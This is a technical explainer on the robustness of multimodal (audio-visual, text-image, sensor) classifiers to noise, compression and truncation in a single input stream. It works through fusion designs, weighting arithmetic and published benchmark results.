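# Robustness of multimodal classifiers to noise, compression and truncation in individual inputs

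## How a multimodal classifier combines its inputs, and what counts as degradation

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. A multimodal classifier bases this choice on several inputs of different kinds, such as the picture and sound of a video, the words and image of a post, or a hospital patient's hourly readings and demographic record. *MULTIBENCH* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 15 datasets for such systems, uses "modality" for any one form in which a signal can reach an observer, such as text or sound. A stream is one input of one modality as it reaches the classifier, so a device with two microphones supplies two streams of the same modality.

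In *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, Kim and Ghosh (2019) give two reasons for combining several inputs in one classifier. The inputs together hold at least as much information about the answer as any one of them, and when one sensor fails, the others may partly compensate. The second benefit is harder to achieve. How well the intact inputs compensate depends on where the model combines them, how much information the inputs share, and how the damaged input was degraded.

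### From a ten-second clip to class scores

*Contrastive Audio-Visual Masked Autoencoder* (Gong, Rouditchenko and colleagues, 2022) describes CAV-MAE, a model that classifies ten-second video clips by what is happening in them. The software measures the sound's energy in 128 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window, which it moves forward 10 milliseconds at a time. This produces a spectrogram, a grid of 1,024 time steps by 128 bands. The software cuts the spectrogram into 512 square patches, each covering about a sixth of a second and an eighth of the bands. It also takes one video frame per second, crops it to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 196 patches.

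Every patch then becomes a token, a vector of 768 numbers. An encoder turns one input stream into useful vectors, called features. CAV-MAE has one encoder for sound and another for frames, each with 11 transformer layers. A transformer layer updates tokens by attention. It compares each token with the others, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and mixes in a weighted sum of the information in the other tokens. In the sound encoder, sound tokens mix only with each other. Fusion happens in the twelfth layer, which receives the sound and frame tokens as one sequence, so any token can draw on any other. A final linear layer turns the result into one score per class, and the model picks the class with the highest score.

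CAV-MAE pairs the whole soundtrack with each of ten frames in turn and averages the ten predictions. Hiss throughout the soundtrack therefore affects the input to all ten, while blur in one frame affects the input to only one. Its successor, *CAV-MAE Sync* (2025), pairs each frame with only the audio segment around it, so a short dropout initially affects only the pairs whose segments overlap it.

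CAV-MAE reached a clean accuracy (accuracy with no damage added) of 65.5% on VGGSound, a set of nearly 200,000 YouTube clips in 309 classes. Single-input classifiers, which are trained and run on one stream, reached 59.5% from sound and 47.0% from the picture.

### Where one stream can first touch the other

*Attention Bottlenecks for Multimodal Fusion* (Nagrani, Yang and colleagues, 2021) classifies fusion by the number of layers the streams pass through before they exchange information. In a 12-layer model, zero means early fusion, twelve means late fusion, and anything between is intermediate, which the paper calls "mid fusion". CAV-MAE, with 11 separate layers, is intermediate but close to late fusion.

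Under early fusion, sound and picture tokens share one sequence from the first layer, so noise in the soundtrack can alter the picture's tokens before the model has processed the picture separately. Each further joint layer can mix them more. *MERP* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a six-layer model of this type to recognise emotions from intact text, video and sound, then replaced one stream with zeros and compared the internal representations with the intact ones, on a scale where 1 means identical structure. Similarity averaged 0.921 after the first layer and 0.794 after the sixth, while attention to the zeroed positions rose from 1.05 to 1.24 times an even share. Zeroing a stream is more drastic than adding hiss to it, and the paper ran this diagnostic only on a densely fused model, so the results don't show how much of the fall in similarity comes from mixing and how much from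 depth alone.

Intermediate fusion combines the streams later, often through cross-attention, in which tokens from one stream query tokens from another. For example, an image token receives a sum Σ aᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the content of audio token i and aᵢ is its weight. A damaged soundtrack can both corrupt the content and shift the weights. *Indirect Attention* (2025) analyses the corrupted content. If independent random noise of variance σ² is added to each of the d numbers in each of n tokens, and the weights stay fixed, the expected squared error is σ²d·Σaᵢ². This falls to σ²d/n when attention is spread evenly and rises to σ²d when it all lands on one token. Spreading attention helps only when the errors in different tokens cancel. A muffled passage shifts neighbouring tokens in the same direction, so averaging over them cancels much less of the error.

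Nagrani and colleagues restrict the exchange between streams further. In their bottleneck design, the streams communicate only through a few extra tokens (four by default). Each stream updates these tokens separately, and the model then averages the two versions. Damage in the audio therefore takes one layer to reach the tokens and another to reach the visual stream. This delay depends on the order of updates. *Cross-Modal Bottleneck Fusion For Noise Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) also describes a sequential scheme, in which the video stream updates the shared tokens first and the audio stream then uses them within the same layer. A flaw in the video reaches the audio in that layer, while a flaw in the audio reaches the video one layer later.

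Late fusion keeps the streams apart until each has its own class scores, which the model then averages. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) argues that this makes late fusion "inherently more robust to missing or noisy modalities". This is true of the features, since hiss in the soundtrack can't change the scores that come from the picture. But the soundtrack's scores still go into the average, and they can decide the result if they are confident and wrong. How much they count depends on the fusion weights. Nagrani and colleagues chose to fuse after layer 8 or 10 because it gave the best results on clean clips, not to contain damage.

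Terminology varies between papers. In *MULTIBENCH*, Liang and colleagues use "late fusion" to mean joining the encoders' features and training a classifier on top. The streams can interact inside that classifier if it has several layers, but not if it has a single linear layer. *SAGG* (2026) writes the single-layer case as f = W[z₁; z₂] + b, where z₁ and z₂ are the features of the two streams, and the product splits into one contribution from each. Even then, the streams are separate only after training. During training, the model computes a single error from all the features and uses it to correct every encoder, so a corrupted soundtrack can change what the picture encoder learns.

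### What an intact stream can replace

Where the streams meet is a property of the model. What one can do for another is first of all a property of the data. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, split the information that two streams X₁ and X₂ carry about a label Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundancy, the information both streams carry, as when a bark and a visible dog each indicate the same class. U₁ and U₂ are the information that only one stream carries. Nagrani and colleagues found that adding the picture raised average precision on "shuffling cards" and "bicycle" by more than 60 points over sound alone, since the sounds of these classes do little to identify them. Fusion brought no such improvement over the better single stream for "bagpiping" and "didgeridoo", which have strong sound signatures.

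S is synergy, the information about the label that is available only from the two streams together. In the textbook case, exclusive-or, the label is 1 when two random bits differ. Neither bit alone carries any information about the label, but the pair determines it, so S is one bit and the other terms are zero. To measure S in general, Liang and colleagues consider every joint distribution that preserves each stream's own relation to the label, and find the one in which the pair carries the least information about the label. S is how much more information the real pair carries than that minimum.

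If X₁ becomes useless, only the information in X₂ remains, which equals R + U₂. The loss is U₁ + S, because X₂ doesn't contain the information unique to X₁, and synergistic information requires both inputs. The effect differs a lot between tasks. On a sarcasm dataset, where the clue often lies in a clash between the words and the way they are spoken, the estimates were 0.30 bits of synergy, 0.14 shared and 0.01 unique to each input, so losing either input removes about two thirds of the information. On a set of intensive-care records, 0.17 of the 0.23 bits were unique to one input, so the loss depends nearly entirely on which input fails.

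Trained models follow the same pattern. Liang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between the accuracy each model lost without a given stream and the unique information the model drew from that stream. Among cases with almost no unique information, the loss correlated with synergy (0.73) but not with redundancy (0.01). These results come from removing streams entirely. A damaged stream keeps part of what it carried, and an ideal classifier would never do worse with it than without it, but a real classifier can.

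Shared information doesn't automatically protect the decision either. Kim and Ghosh show this with a linear model in which each source contains its own part plus a copy of a shared part. A camera and a laser scanner, for instance, both detect that an object is there, but only the camera records its colour. A model can fit clean data perfectly while taking the shared part almost entirely from one source, because the copies are interchangeable when the data is clean. Noise in that source then badly degrades the prediction, even though the other source still contains an intact copy that the model barely uses.

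The single-input figures give a rough scale for losses on the ten-second clip. If the fused model could use one input as well as a classifier trained on that input alone, it would lose 18.5 points with a useless soundtrack and only 6.0 with a useless picture. Gong and colleagues found that a model trained on both streams does somewhat worse when given only one than a model trained for that stream, though the gap was small for sound. VGGSound may also make these losses look smaller than they would be on ordinary video. Its makers used image classifiers to keep clips in which the source of the sound is visible, so its two streams probably have more in common than those of ordinary video.

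### Noise, compression and truncation

Degradation here means non-adversarial damage to an input that is still present. Severity is the setting that controls how strong the damage is.

Noise adds unwanted content to a signal. The usual measure for sound is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is signal power divided by noise power, expressed in decibels. At 20 dB the signal has a hundred times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB the two are equal. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for audio-visual classifiers, scales a noise recording to a chosen SNR and adds it to the soundtrack. For video, it makes random changes to the pixels in the frames.

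Compression removes detail to save space, and coarse settings leave artefacts such as blocky edges. Maharana and colleagues apply JPEG compression to frames. For sound, they split the signal into frequency components and round these more coarsely as the bitrate falls. The resulting error, unlike random noise, depends on the content.

Truncation removes a stretch of the stream and leaves the rest unchanged. Cutting the last four seconds of sound from the example clip empties roughly 200 of the 512 sound patches. No encoder can recover the lost content from the remaining sound.

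The causes are ordinary ones: a poor microphone, a video call on a weak connection, a clip cut off at a platform's length limit.

### Missing, replaced and attacked streams

A missing stream is absent altogether, which the system can usually detect, and the system skips it or fills its place with zeros or a placeholder. A degraded stream arrives in the normal format, often with nothing to mark it as bad. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, build their test around this distinction. They delete words, blur frames or mute part of the sound, but keep every stream present and interpretable to a person. Human checkers judged 80.5% of the damaged pictures and sounds still interpretable and kept them. The two categories overlap at the extreme, since a soundtrack truncated to nothing is a missing stream.

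A replaced stream is clean but comes from something else. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) replace, for example, the sound of a barking dog with that of a bell, and stress that "absence differs from contradiction". Noise weakens the evidence for the right class, and some noise also supplies evidence for a wrong one, as a swap does. For example, Maharana and colleagues mix fire-truck sirens into clips from AudioSet, a dataset in which "emergency vehicle" is one of the classes.

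Degradation can also be deliberate. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, define an attacker's perturbation as the change δ to one stream, no larger than a limit ε, that maximizes the classifier's error. In their tests on action recognition, object detection and sentiment analysis, an attack on one stream could mislead the classifier even when two other streams were clean. The attacked input can still look undamaged. *Robustness of Fusion-based Multimodal Classifiers to Cross-Modal Content Dilutions* (2022) describes a generator that appends relevant, readable text to a post, with wording tuned to cause mistakes. Performance fell by 23.3% on one task and 22.5% on the other, more than when simple rules, such as appending a random link, produced the added text.

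A test with random noise measures an average over many draws, but an attacker needs only the worst point within the limit, and random draws almost never land near it. One frame of the example clip consists of about 150,000 numbers. For small changes, the error grows fastest along one direction in that 150,000-dimensional space. A random change typically has about 1/390 of its length along that direction (one over the square root of 150,000), while an attacker can put the whole length there. Repeating the random test more times therefore barely helps to find the worst case. Kang and colleagues draw each random corruption up to three times and also report the accuracy of the worst draw, which shows how much the average depends on chance but is far from a search for the worst case.

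## What fusion does with an error in one stream

The simplest fusion step is a weighted average of two measurements. It has no encoder, so we can use arithmetic to work out exactly when a noisy stream starts to do harm.

### Averaging two measurements

Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many readings. Each has an error variance (average squared error) of 1, and the two errors are independent. If the first reading gets the weight 1 − w and the second the weight w, the error variance of the result is

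(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂²

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two sensors. Equal weights give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, half the error variance of either sensor alone.

If the second sensor's variance rises to 9 and the weights stay equal, the average has a variance of 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5, while the first sensor alone still has a variance of 1. Averaging is then worse than ignoring the second sensor, even though that sensor still carries some information.

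The best weights are proportional to one over each variance, a rule known as inverse-variance weighting. For variances of 1 and 9, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the variance of the result is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9. *BioSync* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli, 2026), a study of fusion for wearable sensors, gives the variance for any number of streams as one over the sum of their inverse variances. Another stream can only add to that sum, so under this rule even a very noisy stream never makes the result worse. However, applying the rule requires knowing the current variance of every stream.

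With fixed weights, fusion does worse than the first stream alone once the second stream is noisy enough. If the first stream has variance 1 and the second has variance v, equal weights give a variance of (1 + v)/4, which exceeds 1 when v is above 3. For any fixed weight w on the second stream, the crossover is at v = 2/w − 1, which is about 1.2 for a weight of 0.9 and 19 for a weight of 0.1. However, when both streams are clean, a weight of 0.1 gives a variance of 0.82, against 0.5 for equal weights.

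Having more streams reduces the damage from a noisy one but doesn't raise the crossover, the variance above which dropping that stream is better than keeping it. With four equally weighted streams, one with variance 9 and the others with variance 1, the average has a variance of 0.75. Dropping the noisy stream would reduce this to 0.33, and the crossover is at a variance of about 2.3.

The two-sensor average becomes a classifier if the true value is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the sign of the average decides the class. With Gaussian errors, the share of wrong decisions is as follows.

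| Fusion rule | Error variance | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, both streams clean | 0.5 | 7.9% |
| Inverse-variance weights, second stream at variance 9 | 0.9 | 14.6% |
| First stream alone | 1 | 15.9% |
| Equal weights, second stream at variance 9 | 2.5 | 26.4% |

At this noise level, the ideal weights are only 1.3 points better than dropping the noisy stream. Nearly all the avoidable loss comes from weighting that stream as if it were clean.

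### Many weightings fit clean data

Real streams rarely measure exactly the same thing. In the linear model of Kim and Ghosh, the target is

y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃

where z₁ appears only in stream 1, z₂ only in stream 2, and z₃, the shared part, in both. To predict y perfectly from clean data, a linear fusion model needs the weight β₁ on z₁ and β₂ on z₂. It also has one weight for each copy of z₃, g₁ in stream 1 and g₂ in stream 2, and these only have to add up to β₃, so infinitely many splits are perfect on a clean test.

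They differ as soon as one stream is noisy. If independent noise of variance σ² enters every number in stream 1, the expected squared error is σ²(β₁² + g₁²). For stream 2 it is σ²(β₂² + g₂²). Take stream-specific weights of 1 and 1, a shared weight of 4 and noise of variance 1:

| Shared weight in streams 1 and 2 | Clean error | Error with noise in stream 1 | Error with noise in stream 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
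| 2 and 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 and 3.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 13.25 |
| 0 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 17 |

The model with the 0.5 and 3.5 split looks four times as robust as the evenly split model if only stream 1 is noisy, but less than half as robust if only stream 2 is noisy.

How a model splits the shared weight depends on how it was trained. Kim and Ghosh point out that the standard least-squares solution gives the even split, because it has the smallest sum of squared weights of all perfect solutions. This holds only if both copies of the shared part have the same scale. If the copy in stream 2 were about 2.6 times as large, the same method would split the shared weight into 0.5 from stream 1 and 3.5 from stream 2. If the noise in that copy were larger by the same factor, it would do the damage shown in the table.

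Joint training can also make a deep network rely more on one stream than another. When the network combines the streams in a late layer, it can go through a long phase of learning from only one of them. If it has many more parameters than it needs to fit the data, the resulting bias can be permanent.

### Minimising the worst single-stream loss

Kim and Ghosh propose choosing the split by its worst case. Their maximum single-source noise loss, or MAXSSN, is the largest loss that results from adding noise to one stream at a time:

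L = maxᵢ Loss(y, f(x₁, …, xᵢ + εᵢ, …, xₙ))

In the two-stream linear model, they keep the clean error at zero and look for the values of g₁ and g₂ that minimise the larger of the two noise errors. The solution has three cases:

- If β₁² + β₃² ≤ β₂², then g₁ = β₃ and g₂ = 0, and the loss is σ²β₂².
- If β₂² + β₃² ≤ β₁², then g₁ = 0 and g₂ = β₃, and the loss is σ²β₁².
- Otherwise g₁ = (β₃/2)(1 + (β₂² − β₁²)/β₃²) and g₂ = β₃ − g₁, which makes the two noise errors equal.

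When the parts are vectors, the squares are squared lengths. The first two cases arise when one stream's own part has so much weight that noise in that stream always causes the larger error. With stream-specific weights of 1 and 5 and a shared weight of 4, noise in stream 2 causes an error of at least 25, however the shared part is split between the streams. Taking the entire shared part from stream 1 keeps the worst-case error at 25, and noise in stream 1 then causes an error of 17.

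As an example of the third case, let the stream-specific weights be 1 and 3 and the shared weight again be 4. The solution takes 3 of the shared weight from stream 1 and 1 from stream 2, so the stream with the larger stream-specific weight contributes less of the shared weight. The effect of noise is then 1² + 3² = 10 in stream 1 and 3² + 1² = 10 in stream 2.

A common way to make a model robust is to add noise to all its inputs at once during training. In this linear model, that minimises σ²(β₁² + β₂² + g₁² + g₂²). The first two terms don't depend on the split, so training only has to minimise g₁² + g₂², which the even split always does. In the example with weights 1 and 3, the even split's loss from noise is 5 if stream 1 is noisy and 13 if stream 2 is. Compared with the MAXSSN solution, its loss is lower when both streams are noisy (18 against 20) but higher for the worst single stream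 (13 against 10). The two methods agree only when β₁² = β₂², as in the table above. Kim and Ghosh show that otherwise the gap in MAXSSN is at least σ²|β₂² − β₁²|/4 in the third case, and exactly σ²β₃²/4 in the other two.

Whether the worst case is the right target depends on the application. Kim and Ghosh argue that a system which collapses whenever one particular sensor fails is untrustworthy, because some environments will consistently make it fail. Their argument is persuasive for a self-driving car at night, but less so for a video classifier whose soundtrack is noisy nine times as often as its picture. That classifier minimises its average loss over noisy clips by taking only a tenth of the shared part from the soundtrack. With stream-specific weights of 1 and a shared weight of 4, this reduces the average error over those clips from 5 to about 2.4, but raises the error when the picture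 is noisy to 14.

Both approaches choose one split for all examples. A model that could tell which stream was noisy in each example would take the shared part entirely from the other stream, and its error would be 1 whichever stream was noisy. This remaining error comes from the part that only the noisy stream carries. The best fixed split has an error of 5, so most of its error comes from not knowing which stream is noisy.

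### What carries over to deep networks

In a deep network the fusion weights are only half of the calculation, because each encoder can enlarge or suppress an error before it reaches the fusion step. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, analyse nonlinear encoders whose features feed a single linear classifier. They prove that the smallest change to stream 1 that can flip a correct decision is at least

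(score of the correct class − score of its closest rival) / (c₁τ₁)

Both scores are computed on the clean input. The factor c₁ measures how strongly the classifier's choice between the two classes depends on stream 1's features, and τ₁ limits how much a unit change in the raw input can change the evidence from those features. The numerator is the same for both streams, so the stream with the larger product of c and τ has the weaker guarantee. A stream with half the fusion weight of the other has the same guarantee if its encoder is twice as sensitive.

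Yang and colleagues argue that relying on one stream reduces robustness because it makes that stream's c larger and leaves the other encoder poorly trained, which reduces the lead in the numerator. In their tests on Kinetics Sounds, a set of video clips with sound, attacks on the sound did more damage than attacks on the picture, even after training with any of three existing robustness methods. Their bound covers the worst possible change of a given size, so it is more useful for judging which stream is more vulnerable than for predicting how much a given level of hiss will reduce accuracy.

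Training can also change the encoders, which the linear model cannot represent. Kim and Ghosh note that in practice nobody knows which features carry the shared part, so nobody can set the linear model's split directly. When they tested their loss on a car detector, training the whole network worked better overall than retraining only the layers from the fusion step onwards. This suggests that much of the protection has to come from the encoders.

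Nonlinear encoders also undermine the assumption that errors average out to zero. Hiss averages out to zero in the raw waveform, but a spectrogram records energy, which is the square of the signal. The expected energy in each band is the signal's energy plus the noise's, so hiss raises every band on average, even before the network's first layer.

A consistent error in one stream can affect the fused output more or less than random noise does. In the even split from the earlier table, stream 1 has the weights 1 and 2, so random noise of variance 1 in each number produces an expected squared error of 1² + 2² = 5. A fixed offset of 1 in both numbers produces a squared error of (1 + 2)² = 9, because the two errors add up before squaring. If the offsets have opposite signs, they partly cancel, and the squared error is (1 − 2)² = 1.

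Inverse-variance weighting can make such an error much worse. Suppose the second of the two sensors always reads 3 too high but has a variance of only 0.1. The rule gives it 91% of the weight, and the mean squared error is 7.5. The error would be 2.5 with equal weights and 1 with the first sensor alone. A sensor stuck at one value is the extreme case, because its readings don't vary at all.

Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* that an encoder trained to estimate variance can report a low value for a corrupted or misleading input. In their clinical model, the variance predicted for a heart trace fell from 5.3 to 3.3 under severe noise, and the trace's learned reliability weight rose.

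### Attention under noise

Attention computes new weights for every input, so in principle it could shift weight to the clean stream, which a fixed split can't do. Standard training doesn't guarantee that it will. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues explain why with a model of about 1,100 parameters that turns heart, brain, movement and speech measurements into one token each. A token's attention weight depends on its key, which in this model is a linear function of features that average zero. More noise scatters the keys more widely but doesn't move them in any consistent direction, so it doesn't systematically lower the token's weight. But the content that attention passes on grows with the noise.

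A further test used simulated recordings with bursts of interference that pushed a stream's features in one direction. Such offsets shift the attention keys consistently, and the training data contained them too, but the average weights still stayed between 0.21 and 0.31, where 0.25 would be an even share. When the bursts hit the heart and brain streams together, the correlation between the damaged share of a stream and its weight stayed between -0.08 and 0.08. The model is tiny and the data synthetic, so this is evidence that attention can fail to respond to damage, but much weaker evidence about large networks.

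Noise in a stream can increase that stream's weight. Attention exponentiates the tokens' scores before normalising them, so an increase in a token's score raises its weight by more than an equal decrease would lower it. If two streams have the same number of tokens, several hundred each, and every token has a score of 0, each stream gets half of the attention. Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score in one stream raises the average exponential there from 1 to about 1.65, and the stream's share of the attention to 62%. A standard deviation of 2 raises the share to roughly 88%.

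Attention-based fusion can lose a lot of accuracy when one stream contains errors. In *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition*, Usama and Jung (2026) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the audio features of an emotion classifier. Accuracy dropped to 45.3% with attention-based fusion, compared with 71.2% for their own method. They criticize the classifier's output because its class probabilities must add up to one even when the evidence is weak, so noise can lead to a confident prediction. Their method can instead represent a lack of evidence in each stream.

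Other models learn to give a damaged stream less weight. In *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture* (2026), attention trained on corrupted inputs gave a stream less weight the more corrupted it was. The correlation between weight and corruption was −0.64 on a dataset of simple shapes but only −0.29 on MM-IMDb, a set of film posters and plot summaries. *Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* (2026) computes its fusion weights from each stream's estimated variance, and its training included noisy streams. In its example recording, the weights stayed near 0.5 while both streams were clean and shifted to the clean one when the other became noisy. Training with noise probably matters a good deal, but the wearable-sensor model was also trained with noise, and its attention weights barely changed.

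## Noise added to one stream

In the two-sensor example, the variance described the noise completely. A robustness test adds noise to pixels, a waveform or a sentence, where the kind of noise matters as much as the amount.

### Kinds of noise

Image tests mostly use three kinds of noise. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel, much as a camera's electronics do. Shot noise is the random variation in how many photons a pixel collects. If the average is N, the variance is also N, so the typical relative error is 1/√N, which is 10% for a dark pixel with 100 photons and 1% for a bright one with 10,000. Impulse noise turns randomly chosen pixels fully black or white.

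Testers add white noise to audio, which has equal power at every frequency and sounds like hiss; pink noise, which has more of its power at low frequencies; and babble, which is many people talking at once. They also add recordings of machinery, traffic or music, often from MUSAN, a public collection of such sounds.

Text has no signal power, so severity is the share of characters or words changed. Typing errors swap, drop or add letters. Speech-to-text software makes transcription errors, which replace a word with a similar-sounding one. The typing error in "the film was nto bad" produces a string that is rare in the encoder's training data, whereas the transcription error in "the film was now bad" produces an ordinary word and reverses the meaning. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulate transcription errors in *QA-MoE*, a sentiment classifier for words, voice and face, by setting each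 word's vector to zero with probability λ. This can delete a "not" but can't replace it with a wrong word, so it's probably milder than real transcription errors at the same rate.

### Scaling noise to a chosen SNR

To reach a chosen SNR, the tester multiplies the noise by a factor β before adding it to the signal. Maharana and colleagues compute it as

β = √(P_signal / (10^(SNR/10) × P_noise))

where each P is a power, the mean of the squared samples. Multiplying a waveform by β multiplies its power by β², so the scaled noise has exactly the power that the target requires. Take a soundtrack with a power of 0.04 and a noise recording with a power of 0.01:

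| Target SNR | Power of the scaled noise | β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 0.004 | 0.63 |
| 0 dB | 0.04 | 2.00 |
| −5 dB | 0.126 | 3.56 |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of −5 dB, the noise has about 3.2 times the power of the signal. Maharana and colleagues test ratios from 40 dB down to 0 dB, so their noise ranges from a ten-thousandth of the signal's power to equal power.

The SNR formula averages signal power over the whole clip. If a dog barks for one second of an otherwise silent ten-second clip, the average signal power is a tenth of the power during the bark. At a nominal 0 dB, the bark is therefore at 10 dB and easy to hear. As a result, two datasets with different amounts of silence differ in difficulty at the same nominal SNR.

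The formula also does not account for how much the noise resembles the signal. The clearest evidence comes from audio-visual speech recognition, in which a model makes a series of choices rather than one as it transcribes words from sound and lip movements. In *Improving Audiovisual Speech Recognition through Synthetic Visual Data Augmentation* (2026), a video-only model overtook the audio-visual one at about −3 dB when the noise was babble, but only at about −18 dB when it was technical and environmental sounds. The 15 dB gap means that those sounds needed roughly 30 times the power of babble to have the same effect.

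*Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) reports a similar contrast at −10 dB. Several models had word error rates of 26.3% to 40.9% with babble, compared with 2.6% to 7.8% with music or environmental sound. One of them, Omni-AVSR, was trained with babble as the only noise, so unfamiliarity can't explain why babble was harder for it. Babble occupies the same frequencies as the speaker's voice and also supplies evidence for wrong words, as a siren can for a wrong class.

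### What reaches the fusion step

Training shapes an encoder's features only for inputs like those in the training set. A noisy input can produce features that the rest of the network was not trained on, and these may resemble the features of another class.

Barnum, Talukder and Yue (2020), in *On the Benefits of Early Fusion in Multimodal Representation Learning*, found signs that a mismatch between training and test noise can also reduce accuracy when the test data is cleaner. They paired images of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken digits and added white noise to both. When they trained single-input classifiers on noisier data, accuracy on cleaner data fell too, especially for sound. Cleaner data contains more information, so information lost at test time can't explain the fall. The mismatch could explain it, although noisier training data may also have taught the classifiers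 less.

Yarici and AlRegib (2026), in *MER-DG*, measured a related shift directly in the features. They used EPIC-Kitchens, a set of videos with sound in which people perform actions such as cutting, pouring and washing in three different kitchens, and trained on two kitchens at a time. They compared the features of the same action across kitchens, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical structure. Similarity for the video encoder was 0.186 when trained alone and 0.147 when trained jointly with the audio encoder. For the audio encoder, it was 0.263 alone and 0.187 jointly. A new kitchen changes the lighting and layout as well as the background noise, so this is only indirect evidence about noise, but it suggests that joint training can make encoders more sensitive to recording conditions.

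Noise does much more harm when it makes a stream's output confidently wrong than when it only makes the output vaguer, which fusion can handle fairly well. In *Training-Free Robust Multimodal Learning via Sample-Wise Jacobian Regularization*, Gao, Ren and colleagues (2022) analyse a late-fusion rule that multiplies the class probabilities from two separate networks, divides by how common each class is, and rescales the results to add up to one. They show that this is the same as adding the networks' raw class scores, apart from the correction for class frequency.

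Suppose two classes are equally common, and the picture gives the correct one a probability of 80%. If noise leaves the sound giving each class 50%, the fused probability stays at 80%. If the sound gives the wrong class 70%, the products are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the correct class and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for the wrong one, so the fused probability of the correct class is 63%. If the sound gives the wrong class 99%, the correct class falls to 4%. The decision becomes wrong once the sound gives the wrong class a higher probability than the picture gives the correct one, which here is 80%.

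Gao and colleagues tested this rule on AV-MNIST, which pairs degraded digit images with spoken digits. Adding Gaussian noise to the audio at test time reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 80.4%. Late fusion leaves the image scores unchanged, so the whole loss came from changes in the audio scores.

In *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often a classifier's confidence (the probability of its chosen class) rose when they removed a stream. Across five datasets, it rose in 2.8% to 44.4% of cases for one classifier and in 12.5% to 39.2% for another. They also report that confidence can rise when a stream is corrupted. The stream responsible differed between examples, so giving one stream a lower fixed weight would not solve the problem.

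Ma and colleagues treat every rise in confidence after an input is removed as a fault, which is too strict. Suppose a picture indicates a cat with 90% probability and the sound favours a dog by three to one. The correct combined probability of a cat is 75%, and removing the sound should raise it to 90%. Some of the rises they counted were probably justified for this reason.

The noise tests suggest that some of the classifier's confidence was unwarranted. On CUB, a set of bird images, Gaussian noise in the first stream lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 71.2% as its variance setting rose from 0.1 to 0.5. Penalising rises in confidence during training improved accuracy by 1.1 points at the lowest setting and by 9.9 points, to 81.1%, at the highest. The size of the larger gain is uncertain because the unpenalised result at that setting had a standard deviation of nine points between runs. Noise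 in the second stream lowered accuracy on CUB only from 84.4% to 83.6%. On another dataset, Animal, noise in the first stream had little effect, but noise in the second lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 68.5%.

### Noise added to features

Some tests leave the raw signal alone and add noise to the encoder's output. Yarici and AlRegib describe their test as one of input corruption, but the noise enters after the encoders. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to one stream's features, or set those features to zero, and ran the rest of the network as usual. These are the results for their baseline, a standard late-fusion classifier tested on kitchens that it had not seen in training:

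| Change to the features | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.09% | – |
| Video noise, σ = 0.5 | 55.72% | 3.37 |
| Video noise, σ = 1.0 | 51.14% | 7.95 |
| Audio noise, σ = 0.5 | 57.18% | 1.91 |
| Audio noise, σ = 1.0 | 54.73% | 4.36 |
| Video set to zero | 38.47% | 20.62 |
| Audio set to zero | 48.15% | 10.94 |

Video noise seems to do nearly twice as much damage as audio noise, but this may mostly reflect how much the classifier relies on each stream. At σ = 1.0, adding noise to either stream causes about 40% of the loss that zeroing it does. A classifier trained on video alone reached 59.46% in the same kitchens and would have lost nothing to the audio noise, because it doesn't use sound.

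A test that adds noise to the encoders' output features can't show whether the encoders would suppress or amplify real hiss, because they process only a clean signal. Real noise also tends to shift many features together, so the errors can add up, whereas this test changes each feature independently.

The effect of a given σ also depends on the scale of the features. If we double all of an encoder's features and halve the weights that the next layer applies to them, every clean prediction stays the same, but noise with σ = 1.0 now does only as much damage as noise with σ = 0.5 did before. The same σ can therefore do different amounts of damage to two networks that behave identically on clean data. Nor is it equivalent for two streams in one network. The video encoder produces 2,304 features and the audio encoder 512, so the same σ adds 4.5 times as much total noise power to the video features.

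Yarici and AlRegib's training method, MER-DG, lost less than the baseline at σ = 1.0 (6.55 points for video and 2.96 for audio). However, MER-DG penalizes any feature whose standard deviation falls below 1, and the baseline does not. If the baseline's features have a smaller spread, the same σ disturbs them more. Scale probably isn't the whole explanation, because MER-DG also lost less when a stream was set to zero (19.64 points for video and 8.55 for audio), which doesn't involve σ.

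Zhu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by multiplying λ by a reference standard deviation from the training data. If we count the features' variance as the signal, λ = 0.5 corresponds to an SNR of 6 dB in the features and λ = 1 to 0 dB, whatever units the encoder uses. That makes different networks easier to compare, but 6 dB in the features still doesn't correspond to any particular level of hiss in the soundtrack. They also use this noise to simulate video blur. That substitution is doubtful because blur removes fine detail consistently and is likely to push features in a consistent direction rather than scatter them.

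Adding noise to the features is useful for comparing fusion rules that use the same encoders, because each rule then receives the same damaged features. To support a claim about poor microphones or dark rooms, researchers have to add the noise to the raw signal.

### When training includes noise

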